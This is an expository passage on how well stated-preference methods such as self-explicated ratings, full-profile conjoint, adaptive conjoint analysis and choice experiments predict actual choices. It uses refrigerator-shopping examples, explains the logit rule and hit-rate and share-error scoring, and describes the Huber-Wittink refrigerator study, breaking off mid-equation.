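# Do Stated Preferences Predict Choice? The Predictive Validity of Preference Elicitation Procedures

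## What stated preferences are and what it means for them to predict choice

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, value or would choose, in answer to a question. For example, a shopper might tell an interviewer that low running costs matter most to her in a refrigerator. If a month later she buys the cheapest refrigerator in the store, which uses more electricity than most of the others, an observer might infer that she prefers a low price to low running costs. Economists call a preference inferred from what a person chose a revealed preference.

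Companies, health services and governments ask people such questions largely to find out what they will do. How accurately the answers predict choices depends partly on how the researcher asks.

The shopper's remark is not enough to predict which refrigerator she will buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparison in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. The shopper named a feature but didn't compare refrigerators. A forecaster has to estimate how much more she would pay for a model that saves, say, $20 a year in electricity, and she didn't mention an amount.

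An elicitation procedure gets that figure by asking about preferences in a fixed way and applying a rule that turns the answers into numbers. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) traces the practice to a 1931 paper by the psychologist Leon Thurstone. He asked people how many pairs of shoes they would need with six hats to like that bundle as much as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. His rule assumed that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the quantity, so that a bundle is worth *a* × log(hats) + *b* × log(shoes). If someone answers 11, then *a* log 8 + *b* log 8 = *a* log 6 + *b* log 11, and *a* is about 1.1 times as large as *b*. From that ratio, one can predict which of any two bundles of hats and shoes the person would take.

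Thurstone never checked whether filling in blanks is enough like shopping on a budget to predict it, which Ben-Akiva and colleagues regard as the most serious gap in his work. When he presented the paper, the economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch criticised it, doubting that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour inside one. In 1942 W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman went further and thought it unlikely that any experiment on human beings could fix this problem. All of them were worried about predictive validity, which is how accurately a measure forecasts choices that were not used to build it.

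### Why researchers ask instead of watching

There would be less need to ask people what they prefer if we could watch them choose among exactly the options of interest, but often we can't. *Experimental Analysis of Choice* (Carson, Louviere and colleagues, 1994) gives the example of a company that wants to know how buyers would react to a product or feature that no store sells yet. Similarly, patients' choices cannot reveal a preference for a treatment that no hospital offers.

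The problem is harder for public goods. People don't buy cleaner air directly, and some value a remote forest they will never visit, which is an example of what economists call non-use value. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston et al., 2017) describes stated preference methods as the only available way to estimate non-use value.

Even plentiful purchase data can be hard to interpret. If every efficient refrigerator in a town also carried a famous brand and cost $200 more than the rest, sales records could not separate the effect of the brand from the effect of a lower electricity bill, because the two would always occur together. Carson and colleagues name this lack of variation in market data as one of the main reasons for running choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly pick from sets of described options. The researcher can put the famous brand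 on an inefficient model and observe what people choose. A survey also avoids another problem with market data, which is that sellers set their prices partly in response to what buyers want.

Several fields developed methods to fill these gaps, at first mostly with little contact between them. In the 1970s, market researchers developed conjoint analysis, a family of methods that infers how much people value each feature of a product from their judgments of whole products. Environmental economists independently developed contingent valuation, which asks people directly what they would pay for something like the protection of a forest; an early example was a 1963 doctoral thesis on the Maine woods. Health economists adopted choice experiments to study treatments and services. Social psychologists asked more generally whether attitudes and intentions of any kind predict what people later do.

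Some of these fields can check their predictions more easily than others. A company that forecasts sales of a new refrigerator will learn the sales figures within a year or two. Contingent valuation, as Ben-Akiva and colleagues point out, usually has no market purchases to check its accuracy against, so it relies on economic theory, analogy with studies of ordinary consumer goods, and a few checks of internal consistency. The lack of a market is also why researchers ask people for their preferences in the first place.

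### Samuelson's proposal to use choice alone

The opposite policy is to ignore what people say. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists at the time explained demand by the satisfaction, or utility, that goods gave a buyer, but nobody could observe utility. Samuelson wanted to "start anew" by dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

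In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that she should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Say that bread and cheese both cost $1, and a woman buys four loaves and two cheeses for $6. She could have bought two loaves and three cheeses for $5, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next week cheese costs $3. If she now buys two loaves and three cheeses for $11, when her old basket would have cost $10, she has broken the axiom.

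Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 to rule out circles of any length, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases, which is all a researcher ever has, and how to construct a utility function that fits the purchases if they pass. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists now use these tools to fit a utility function to observed choices and then predict choices from new sets of options. The programme, which began by rejecting utility, thus produced a method for estimating it. Used this way, revealed preference is itself a forecasting method. It predicts from past choices, as a survey predicts from answers, and it can also be wrong about the next choice.

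Inferring a preference from a purchase also requires assumptions about the buyer that the purchase cannot confirm, the most important being about what the buyer believes. Beck repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Inferring that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions about what Sam will eat next. Consumer choice theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that buyers have all the relevant information about what they are buying. That is a strong assumption to make about someone choosing a refrigerator, who may not have read the energy labels or may think all modern models use about the same amount of power.

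The observer also has to know which options were open to the buyer. If the efficient models were out of stock, buying the cheap refrigerator reveals very little about the buyer's preferences. Those preferences have to stay the same between observations, and the woman with the bread and cheese may have had guests in the second week. Finally, the menu must not change what the options mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who gladly stays for tea at a friend's house, but on the next visit hurries home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor's choices are inconsistent by the weak axiom, though most people would say that the second offer had taught the visitor something about the friend.

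Economists and philosophers still disagree about how much of Samuelson's proposal economists accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely declined to follow him in excluding mental states. Beck rejects the view that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour, but thinks it still has considerable influence among economists. Hands observes in *The Road to Rationalization* that advanced textbooks present two separate approaches, one starting from a person's tastes and the other from behaviour.

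The shopper's purchase does not prove that her answer was false. She may have told the interviewer what sounded sensible, or she may have meant what she said and then found that the more efficient model saved $15 a year in electricity but cost $400 more. Someone who cares a good deal about running costs could still buy the cheaper model at those prices. A test of predictive validity cannot show by itself which of these happened. It uses the choice as the standard, rightly or wrongly, and measures how often the forecast matches it. The test works the same way whether an answer is a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, as some philosophers hold, or one more piece of behaviour, as others do.

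### Three kinds of test

Researchers say that a procedure "predicts choice" on the strength of quite different tests.

The easiest test to run uses only survey answers. A researcher estimates the shopper's preferences from most of her answers, then uses the estimates to predict her answer to a question left out of the estimation, called a holdout task, such as choosing one of three described refrigerators. This shows whether the procedure has summarised her answers well enough to reproduce another one. But she gives that answer in the same sitting, from the same kind of description, and spends nothing. If she overstates her concern for electricity use in the ratings, she will probably overstate it in the holdout task too, and the forecast will succeed because both contain the same error.

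In a laboratory test, the experimenter gives participants money, lets them choose among real products and makes them pay for what they take. Acting on an exaggerated preference now costs them money, so the test can detect the exaggeration. The conditions are still artificial in other ways, because the experimenter lays the options side by side, explains the features under study and asks for a decision on the spot.

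The remaining test compares the forecast with a decision the person makes later in ordinary life, such as the purchase at the store. Influences that the laboratory excluded can affect this decision, including salespeople, advertising, a spouse's opinion, a sale on another model, and the weeks in between. This makes the test the most relevant one for predicting what people will do, but also the hardest to interpret when the forecast is wrong. A procedure can measure last month's preferences well and still fail to predict the purchase because the person has since had a burst pipe or a pay cut.

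External validity is predictive validity against decisions made outside the survey. Carson and colleagues require not only accurate forecasts but also evidence that people choose by the same process, and attach the same values to features, in the experiment as in the market. Hypothetical bias is the gap between answers that have no consequences and choices that do. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* treats it as one component of external validity and found that studies define it in too many different ways to measure it consistently. A procedure could be free of hypothetical bias and pass every laboratory test, yet still fail to predict choices in a store because the survey described the products more clearly than the store does.

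When Carson and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 1994, few studies had compared stated preferences with behavior outside the survey, and the reviewers called the results encouraging but incomplete. In one study they cite, choice models tracked changes in public transport use in Xenia, Ohio, after a tornado in the early 1970s. Another built a model from a sample of students who took a college entrance exam in 1987 and compared it with the colleges that some of them eventually chose. It found no statistically detectable difference between the values underlying the model and those underlying the actual choices, though this does not show that the values were equal. In a study of traffic management devices, however, values estimated at one time could not explain whether the community accepted the devices after they were installed. Residents may have learned something from living with the devices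 that they could not have learned from a questionnaire, though the result alone does not establish that.

### Predicting a person, a share or a sum of money

Tests also differ in whether they score predictions about individuals or about the group. Suppose that, of 100 shoppers choosing between two refrigerators, 60 buy model A and 40 buy model B. One procedure predicts 60 shoppers' choices correctly but wrongly assigns 20 of A's buyers to B and 20 of B's buyers to A. Because these errors cancel, it predicts the market shares exactly. A cruder procedure predicts that everyone will buy A. It is also right about 60 shoppers, but it underestimates B's share by 40 percentage points. A manufacturer planning production would prefer the first procedure, since its errors about individuals don't affect the totals. Such errors would matter to a doctor trying to work out which treatment a particular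 patient would choose.

A product's share of choices in a survey may differ from its share of the market. Carson and colleagues imagine asking a random sample of people which of three brands of computer they would prefer for home use. Someone who knows computers from work may strongly favour one brand but not want a computer at home. Unless the survey offers the option of buying nothing, that person's answer counts as demand.

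Researchers commonly treat the values that people attach to features in a survey as equivalent to those implied by their purchases if one set is a constant multiple of the other, since people may choose more erratically in one setting without wanting different things. This is a reasonable test of whether the two sets agree on trade-offs, such as price counting twice as much as running costs, but not of whether they predict the same market shares. In the most common statistical model of choice, halving every value turns a predicted split of 90 to 10 into one of 75 to 25, so a survey can measure trade-offs correctly and still predict sales poorly.

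Amounts of money are the hardest thing to predict because they have an absolute scale. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. Suppose three shoppers say they would pay up to $1,200, $1,000 and $800 for a new refrigerator, but each would actually pay at most half that amount. The survey ranks the shoppers correctly but predicts that all three will buy at $700, when none of them will.

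## How answers become a predicted choice and how the prediction is scored

Most elicitation procedures do not ask the shopper what she would pay or which refrigerator she will buy. They estimate how much each feature adds to her liking for a refrigerator. The researcher can then add up the features of any model, including models that did not appear in the survey. In the vocabulary of the field, a feature such as price is an attribute, and the value it takes, such as $700, is a level. The estimated contribution of one level to a person's liking for a product is a partworth. The utility of a product, *U*, is the sum of its partworths:

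*U* = partworth of its price + partworth of its electricity use + partworth of its brand + …

Suppose this shopper's partworths are 3 for a price of $700, 1 for a price of $900, 2.5 for low electricity use and 0 for high use. If the brands are equal, an efficient $900 model has a utility of 3.5 and a wasteful $700 model has a utility of 3, so the predicted choice is the efficient one.

Adding up partworths assumes that a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another, but someone with a 60-centimetre gap in the kitchen will not buy a 70-centimetre refrigerator at any discount. It also assumes that a level is worth the same in every product. Eggers, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, give the example of people who like large e-book readers in white and small ones in black. Separate partworths for size and colour cannot represent that taste.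 A researcher can add a term for each combination of size and colour, but must then estimate more numbers from the same answers. According to *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models*, leaving such terms out often predicts individual preferences better, even when the terms belong in the true model, because the extra estimates are so imprecise. Averaging over many people cancels much of that imprecision but does not make up for a missing term, so a model with the extra terms may still predict shares better.

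The main procedures differ in what they ask people to judge, and so in how the researcher gets from the answers to the partworths.

### Rating features and rating whole products

In the self-explicated method, the shopper rates the levels of each attribute, say from 0 to 10, and then rates how important each attribute is. The researcher multiplies the two ratings to get the partworth of each level. If the shopper gives $700 a 10, $900 a 5 and $1,100 a 0, and rates the importance of price at 8, the partworths of the three prices are 80, 40 and 0. If she gives low electricity use a 10 and high use a 0, and rates the importance of electricity use at 6, the partworths are 60 and 0. The researcher doesn't need to estimate the weights statistically because the shopper states them directly.

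The method depends on what the respondent takes "importance" to mean. *The ACA/Web v6.0 Technical Paper* (2007), from Sawtooth Software, which sells survey software, gives the example of airline tickets. If every ticket costs between $100 and $101, price cannot matter to the choice of airline, but if tickets cost between $10 and $1,000, it probably matters a great deal. A question about the importance of price in general therefore has no definite answer, so the company's surveys ask about the importance of the difference between the best and worst levels on offer. Even then, people who call every attribute important end up with partworths that distinguish too little between attributes. A survey that lists both "low running costs" and "good energy rating" may also count the same concern twice by giving it two partworths.

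The full-profile method never asks about importance. The shopper sees refrigerators described on every attribute at once and rates each as a whole, and the researcher works out from the pattern of ratings what each level must have contributed. Imagine that she gives these ratings out of 10:

| | Low electricity use | High electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | 9 | 6 |
| $900 | 7 | 4 |

The $700 models average 7.5 and the $900 models 5.5, so the lower price is worth 2 points to her. The efficient models average 8 and the wasteful ones 5, so low electricity use is worth 3 points. Real ratings rarely fit this neatly, so the researcher uses regression to find the partworths whose sums have the smallest total squared difference from the ratings.

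The number of possible products grows quickly as attributes are added. Three attributes with three levels each and one with four make 108 combinations. Researchers show people a carefully chosen fraction of these, which is enough to estimate the partworths as long as certain combinations of levels have no special effect of their own. Eggers and colleagues show how eight products can replace the full sixteen in a study of four two-level attributes. With only those eight, the researcher cannot tell the effect of the fourth attribute from a special effect of combining the first two.

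Even an efficient selection can be too long for a respondent. Sawtooth Software calculates that twelve attributes with four levels each require estimating 35 values per person. Its rule of thumb is three answers per value, which means 105 questions. The company recommends full-profile ratings for about six attributes or fewer.

### Adaptive conjoint analysis

Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) is a computer interview designed for studies with many attributes. It dates back to a 1977 project for the US Department of Defense on how to make military careers more attractive. About 1,300 young men answered questions about 12 attributes with 38 levels, using terminals connected to a central computer by telephone. The calls and computer time were expensive, so the researchers let each person's early answers determine the later questions in order to learn more from a shorter interview. In the 1990s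 ACA was the most widely used conjoint software in the world.

The interview begins with self-explicated ratings, which the program converts into starting partworths. Suppose the shopper rates three brands at 3, 2 and 1. The program subtracts the average to get 1, 0 and −1. It then shrinks the values so the best and worst are one point apart, which gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and multiplies them by the attribute's importance on a scale from 1 to 4. With an importance of 3, the starting partworths are 1.5, 0 and −1.5.

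Next, the shopper compares pairs of refrigerators. The first pairs usually describe each refrigerator on only two attributes. She says which she prefers and how strongly, and the program records a number from −4 (strongly prefers the left one) to +4 (strongly prefers the right one). For each pair, the program tries to choose two refrigerators with nearly equal utilities according to its current estimates, because the researcher would learn nothing from asking whether she prefers high quality at a low price to low quality at a high price.

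After every answer the program adjusts the partworths in proportion to how wrong its prediction was. Suppose the starting partworths are 1 for a price of $700, −1 for $900, 1.5 for low electricity use and −1.5 for high use. On the left of the screen is a wasteful $700 model, with a utility of −0.5, and on the right an efficient $900 model, with a utility of 0.5. The predicted answer is the difference, +1. But the shopper answers −2, a moderate preference for the cheap one, so the prediction was 3 points too high. The general formula is

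new partworths = old partworths + *v* × (answer − predicted answer) / (1 + *v*·*z*)

Here *z* is a list with +1 for each level on the right, −1 for each level on the left and 0 for all others. The list *v* controls how far each partworth moves. For the first pair, *v* is the same as *z*, and the product *v*·*z* is 4 because four levels are on the screen. The adjustment is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. The two levels on the left gain 0.6 and the two on the right lose 0.6. The price partworths become 1.6 and −1.6, and the partworths for electricity use become 0.9 and −0.9, so price now affects the forecast more than electricity use does. For the same pair, the program would now predict −1.4, much closer to her answer. In later rounds, *v* also reflects the pairs she has already judged, and levels that have appeared frequently move less.

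The program uses these running estimates mainly to choose the next question. At the end, the 2007 version estimates a new set of partworths from the pairs alone and takes a weighted average of the new and starting sets. If she answered *t* pairs covering *n* levels, the starting partworths get a weight of *n*/(*n* + *t*). With 20 levels and 10 pairs, that weight is two thirds, so the final partworths can still depend mostly on her direct ratings.

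In an optional last step, the respondent sees several refrigerators, from the worst she could imagine buying to the best, and says how likely she would be to buy each. If she answers 5 percent for the worst and 95 percent for the best, she evidently reacts strongly to the differences between them, which she doesn't if she answers 40 and 60 percent. The program stretches or compresses each person's utilities to match their answers.

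### Choice experiments and the logit rule

In a choice experiment, the shopper sees a small menu of refrigerators and picks one, then does the same with another menu. Many surveys also let her choose none. Most menus have two to five options. Eggers and colleagues found 42 choice experiments published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* between 2000 and 2017, and the largest group, 14 of them, used 11 to 15 menus per person. Ben-Akiva and colleagues trace the method's present form to work by Jordan Louviere and others in 1983, and credit Daniel McFadden with showing a few years later how to analyse the answers with the same tools as market purchases.

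Picking from a menu resembles shopping more than rating does, but each answer contains less information. The shopper has to read three or four full descriptions, and the researcher learns only which one she liked best, with no indication of how close the others came. To get from her picks to partworths, the researcher needs a rule that links utilities to choices. The most common is the logit rule, which gives the probability that she picks option *i* as

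*P*(*i*) = exp(*sU*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*sU*ⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over all the options on the menu, and *s* is the scale.

The usual justification for the logit rule is that many things besides the attributes in the survey affect a choice. The shopper may be tired, misread a price, or dislike the look of a door handle. Random utility theory represents these influences by adding a random amount to the utility of each option and assuming that the shopper takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, the logit rule gives the probability of each choice.

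The scale *s* measures how consistently choices follow the utilities. When *s* is 0, the shopper is equally likely to pick any option, and when it is very large, she nearly always picks the one with the highest utility. If one of two refrigerators has a utility 1 point higher, she picks it 73 percent of the time with *s* = 1 and 88 percent of the time with *s* = 2. A low *s* can result from what the survey leaves out. Someone who always buys the quietest refrigerator will seem erratic in a survey that omits noise.

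The researcher then finds the partworths that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Eggers and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data in which 200 people each choose ten times among three e-book readers and buying none. With four options, random guessing would give the chosen one a probability of 25 percent. The single set of partworths that best fits all 200 people gives it a probability of about 32 percent (a geometric average, since the method multiplies probabilities).

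One set of partworths for everybody can be misleading. In this example, white is the best colour and six inches the best screen size for the sample as a whole, so a manufacturer might make a white six-inch reader. But when Eggers and colleagues divide the sample into three groups with different tastes, that reader is no group's favourite. The largest group, 59 percent of the people, prefers a black six-inch reader, and the other two prefer white readers with a smaller or a larger screen.

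Ten picks are too few to estimate a full set of partworths for one person from her answers alone. Researchers who want to predict individual choices therefore often use hierarchical Bayes estimation, which first estimates how tastes vary across the whole sample and then combines that distribution with each person's own picks. A shopper who has given little information gets partworths close to the typical ones, and the more clearly her picks differ from the norm, the further her estimates move from it. Because predictive success depends on the statistical method as well as the questions, a difference in accuracy between a survey that uses hierarchical Bayes and one that uses simple regression may have nothing to do with their questions.

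### From utilities to shares

Suppose that a group of shoppers all have the same utilities for three refrigerators, 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, and that 60, 30 and 10 percent of them actually buy each one. The logit rule gives these predictions:

| Refrigerator | Utility | Predicted share, *s* = 1 | Predicted share, *s* = 2 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 49% | 63% | 60% |
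| B | 0.8 | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| C | 0.2 | 18% | 9% | 10% |

Both forecasts make A the most likely choice, but only the forecast with *s* = 2 comes close to the actual shares. Researchers compare forecasts using the mean absolute error of shares, which is the average gap between the predicted and observed share of each option, ignoring the sign. Here it falls from 7.3 percentage points with *s* = 1 to 2.1 with *s* = 2, computed from the unrounded shares.

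A choice experiment cannot estimate *s* separately from the partworths, because doubling every partworth and halving *s* would lead to the same choices. Software usually sets *s* to 1, so the size of the partworths reflects how consistent the answers are. Ratings need an extra step because points on a 10-point scale have no fixed relation to the probability of buying anything. This is why ACA includes its questions about likelihood of purchase.

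Researchers can also use holdout tasks to find the scale. Orme (2015), in *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, advises lowering *s* if the forecast gives the most popular products too large a share, and raising it if the predicted shares are too even. In the example, an *s* of about 1.8 would bring the error below half a point. But a researcher who picks *s* to fit those choices has used them for estimation, so testing the forecast requires a further set of choices.

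Some predictions do not depend on the scale. In the e-book example, raising the price by one euro lowers utility by 0.028, and a white e-reader has a utility 0.478 higher than a silver one. Dividing the second number by the first gives about €17, which is how much more people would pay on average for white. Doubling *s* would double both numbers and leave the €17 unchanged.

The logit rule has a well-known tendency to overpredict the combined share of similar products. Suppose the maker of refrigerator A launches an identical model under a different name. We would expect the two to split A's 49 percent. With *s* = 1, the logit rule instead gives each of them 33 percent, or 66 percent together, and cuts B to 22 percent and C to 12. This happens because the ratio between the shares of any two options depends only on their own utilities, so a new option takes customers from all the others in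 proportion to their existing shares. In the textbook example, a city paints half its red buses blue, and the rule wrongly predicts that some drivers will switch to the bus.

A simple alternative, the first-choice rule, assigns each person to the product with the highest utility for them and counts the people assigned to each product. It handles identical products correctly, because copies of A can only split the people who already preferred A. But it treats a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one, and in the example it would give A all the buyers. Sawtooth Software recommends a compromise called randomized first choice, which adds random variation to each person's partworths many times and counts first choices each time. Products with the same features share much of this variation, so their utilities tend to rise and fall together and they compete mainly with each other.

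### Hit rates, share errors and chance

The hit rate is the share of individual choices that a model predicts correctly. The predicted choice for each person is the option with the highest utility. In the example, this is A for everyone, so the hit rate is 60 percent whether *s* is 1 or 2. Changing *s* can improve the forecast of shares, but it cannot affect the hit rate because it never changes the order of the utilities.

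Huber, Wittink and colleagues (1993) used both measures in their refrigerator study, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, which became a standard reference on the subject. They presented the mean absolute error of shares as new, but a closely related measure had appeared a year earlier. In a 1992 comparison described by Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998), Terry Elrod and colleagues had students evaluate apartments for rent. The researchers mainly wanted to predict each apartment's share of choices, and they scored the forecasts partly by their mean absolute deviation.

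A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. Picking at random gives an expected hit rate of 50 percent with two options, 33 with three and 25 with four. A model that correctly predicts 60 percent of choices among four options achieves 47 percent of the possible improvement over random guessing, (60 − 25)/(100 − 25). One that correctly predicts 70 percent of choices between two options achieves only 40 percent. Random guessing is also a low standard when one option is popular. In the refrigerator example, anyone who knows that A sells best can reach 60 percent by always predicting A, without asking shoppers about their preferences.

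Share errors also have a chance level, which is the error of a forecast that gives every option an equal share. A forecast of one third for each refrigerator would miss the actual shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent by 17.8 points on average. If the actual shares had been 35, 33 and 32 percent, the same forecast would miss by only about 1 point and would seem accurate. For this reason Orme advises against holdout tasks in which all the options are equally attractive, as well as tasks in which one option is obviously best, and suggests aiming for shares of roughly 50, 30 and 20 percent. With ten products, most shares are small and so are most errors, which makes it hard to compare mean absolute errors between studies with different numbers of options.

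Mean hit probability is the average probability that the model gave to the option each person chose, so a correct prediction scores higher when the model gave it a higher probability. *validateHOT* (Schramm and Lichters, 2025) includes it alongside the hit rate in software for analysing holdout tasks. In the refrigerator example it rises from 41 percent with *s* = 1 to 47 percent with *s* = 2. But a perfectly accurate forecast of 60, 30 and 10 percent would score only 46 percent, while a forecast that everyone will buy A would score 60 percent. Because an exaggerated forecast can score higher than an accurate one, the shares still need to be checked separately.

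The choice of holdout tasks affects all these scores. Orme notes that two tasks are enough to reveal a serious mistake in the data or the analysis but too few to decide which of two methods predicts better. He cites work by Keith Chrzan suggesting about five tasks if the methods differ moderately or greatly, and perhaps fifteen or more if they differ only a little. The strictest test uses the partworths of one group of people to predict the choices of another, because a model with many parameters can fit the peculiarities of the people it was built on and predict other people's choices less accurately.

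### How unreliable choices limit the hit rate

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and no model can predict a choice better than the person's own consistency allows. Suppose that people who face the same two refrigerators twice in a survey make the same choice 80.5 percent of the time. Assume that each person has a true preference, that each answer departs from it with the same probability *e*, and that an error on one occasion does not make an error on the other more or less likely. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which has a probability of 2*e*(1 − *e*). So

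1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.805

and *e* is about 0.11. Even a forecaster who knew everyone's true preference would be wrong whenever someone made an error, and the best possible hit rate is therefore about 89 percent.

The limit is lower if some questions are harder than others. Suppose people never err on half of the questions and repeat their choice only 61 percent of the time on the other half. The overall repeat rate is still 80.5 percent, but the error rate on the hard questions is about 27 percent. The average error rate is then 13 percent, and the best possible hit rate is 87 percent. In the most extreme case, people answer 39 percent of the questions at random and the rest perfectly. Their average error rate is 19.5 percent, so no forecaster can expect a hit rate above 80.5 percent. The same arithmetic applies if some people are more careful than others. A repeat rate of 80.5 percent is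 therefore compatible with any limit from 80.5 percent up to the 89 percent obtained by assuming equal error rates.

The other assumption, that errors are independent, can also fail in ways that make people look more reliable than they are. If the shopper misreads the same label twice, her answers agree although both are wrong. She may also remember what she chose a few minutes ago and repeat it to seem consistent. Some respondents click on the same position every time to finish quickly, so Orme recommends changing the order of the options when a holdout task comes up again.

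Repeat rates in published research are often no higher than in this example. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent political science studies in which people choose between pairs of options, such as candidates for office. Across thirteen surveys with 9,472 respondents, people who saw an identical choice again moments later picked the same option only about 75 percent of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely both times, the best possible hit rate is 85 percent. Ratings can be just as unstable. In a 1991 study described by Sawtooth Software, William McLauchlan had 604 grocery shoppers rate five imaginary stores before and after an ACA interview, and about 40 percent changed their minds about which was best. This instability accounted for more than half of the error in predicting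 the ratings.

In an example from Orme, a survey predicts only half of the holdout choices, but people repeat their own holdout choices only half of the time. He suggests that the model may therefore be doing about as well as it can. This is right for a choice between two options, because people who repeat half of their choices are no more consistent than if they chose at random. With four options, if errors fall equally on the other three, people who repeat half of their choices follow their true preference about 68 percent of the time. A model that predicted those preferences would have a hit rate of about 68 percent, so a model with a hit rate of 50 percent still has room to improve.

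Errors in the choices also make good and bad procedures look more alike. Suppose one procedure identifies people's true preference between two refrigerators 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. If people choose the refrigerator they like less 11 percent of the time, the procedures' hit rates will be about 81 and 73 percent, and the gap between them will shrink from 10 points to about 8.

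Predictions of shares do not face the same limit. If 80 percent of people truly prefer refrigerator A to B, and everyone has an 11 percent chance of choosing the wrong one, A will get about 73 percent of the choices. A model with a suitable scale can predict that figure exactly without knowing who will make a mistake. The test of a share forecast is limited mostly by the number of people in it. With 150 respondents, the observed share of an option that half of all buyers prefer will typically be about 3 points off by chance.

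Whether a forecast should aim for 73 percent depends on its purpose. If people take more care with a real purchase, A's share in stores will be closer to 80 percent. Clayton and colleagues treat such errors as a source of bias and propose using the repeat rate to correct for them. Assuming equal errors, subtracting 0.11 from the observed share and dividing the result by 0.78 (1 − 2*e*) recovers the original 80 percent.

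### Yes-or-no decisions

Many of the decisions researchers want to predict are yes-or-no rather than choices among products. Examples are whether a patient accepts a vaccination and whether a farmer joins a conservation scheme. The hit rate can be very misleading for such decisions if most people decide the same way.

Say a clinic offers a vaccination to 100 patients, of whom 80 accept and 20 decline. A model based on a choice experiment correctly predicts 76 of the acceptances and 8 of the refusals. Its hit rate, the share of all choices it predicts correctly, is 84 percent, barely better than the 80 percent from predicting that everyone will accept. Sensitivity is the share of acceptances predicted correctly, here 76 out of 80, or 95 percent. Specificity is the share of refusals predicted correctly, here 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. The model thus predicts acceptances well and refusals poorly.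 Predicting that everyone will accept has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 0.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The logit rule gives each patient a probability of accepting, and a natural cutoff is to predict "yes" above 50 percent. A clinic that wants to telephone patients who are likely to refuse might predict "yes" only above 70 percent. The model might then identify 14 of the 20 refusals but only 60 of the 80 acceptances. Specificity would rise to 70 percent, sensitivity would fall to 75 percent, and the hit rate would drop from 84 to 74 percent. The clinic would miss 6 refusals instead of 12 but make 20 unnecessary calls instead of 4, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a refusal is more than about 2.7 times as bad as making an unnecessary call.

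## The refrigerator study of Huber, Wittink, Fiedler and Miller

Around 1990, market researchers disagreed about whether full-profile ratings or Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) predicted choices better. Full-profile ratings, the older method, accounted for 61 percent of commercial conjoint projects in the United States in the early 1980s, according to surveys of research firms. ACA went on sale in 1985 and spread quickly. In Europe, it accounted for 42 percent of projects between 1986 and 1991, compared with 24 percent for full-profile ratings.

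The marketing professors Joel Huber and Dick Wittink and the market researchers John Fiedler and Richard Miller compared the two methods by having the same people do both. They presented their first results in 1991 at a conference run by Sawtooth Software, the company that sells ACA. In 1993 they published a fuller analysis, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*.

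They recruited 400 shoppers in 11 American cities and got usable answers from 393. Each shopper judged refrigerators that varied on either five or nine attributes. Everyone completed both an ACA interview and a set of full-profile ratings, some starting with ACA and others with the ratings. For the holdout tasks, the researchers showed people two pairs of refrigerators and two sets of three, and had them choose from each twice.

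Some shoppers are easier to predict than others, so testing both methods on the same people makes the comparison fairer. But doing one task may change how people do the next, so the researchers used both orders. They also ran both tasks on a computer to rule out differences caused by using a computer for one and paper for the other.

Huber and colleagues found that ACA predicted better than full profile with both five and nine attributes. Advice that Paul Green and V. Srinivasan gave in 1990 implied that full profile would have the advantage with five. Sawtooth Software's *Is ACA the Appropriate Technique?* recounts that they recommended full profile for studies with six attributes or fewer and suggested considering ACA only above ten.

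### ACA against full profile

The 1991 report gives these hit rates:

| | ACA | Full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders together | 0.726 | 0.685 |
| Corrected for inconsistent answers | 0.781 | 0.730 |
| First choices from sets of three | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| When people did this task first | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| When people did this task second | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Overall, ACA correctly predicted about 4 more choices in every 100 than full profile did. The gap was wider for the sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. For those sets, ACA achieved 44 percent of the possible improvement over guessing, and full profile achieved 31 percent.

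The correction in the second row accounts for people who changed their minds between the two rounds of choices. Suppose a shopper sees refrigerators A and B twice and picks A once and B once. A model that predicts A will be right once and wrong once, and so will a model that predicts B. Every model therefore has a hit rate of 50 percent on pairs that people answered inconsistently.

To remove this effect, one can work out the hit rate for only those choices that people repeated. The published figures fit a repeat rate of 80.5 percent. If *h* is the hit rate for repeated choices, ACA's overall hit rate is

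0.805 × *h* + 0.195 × 0.5 = 0.726

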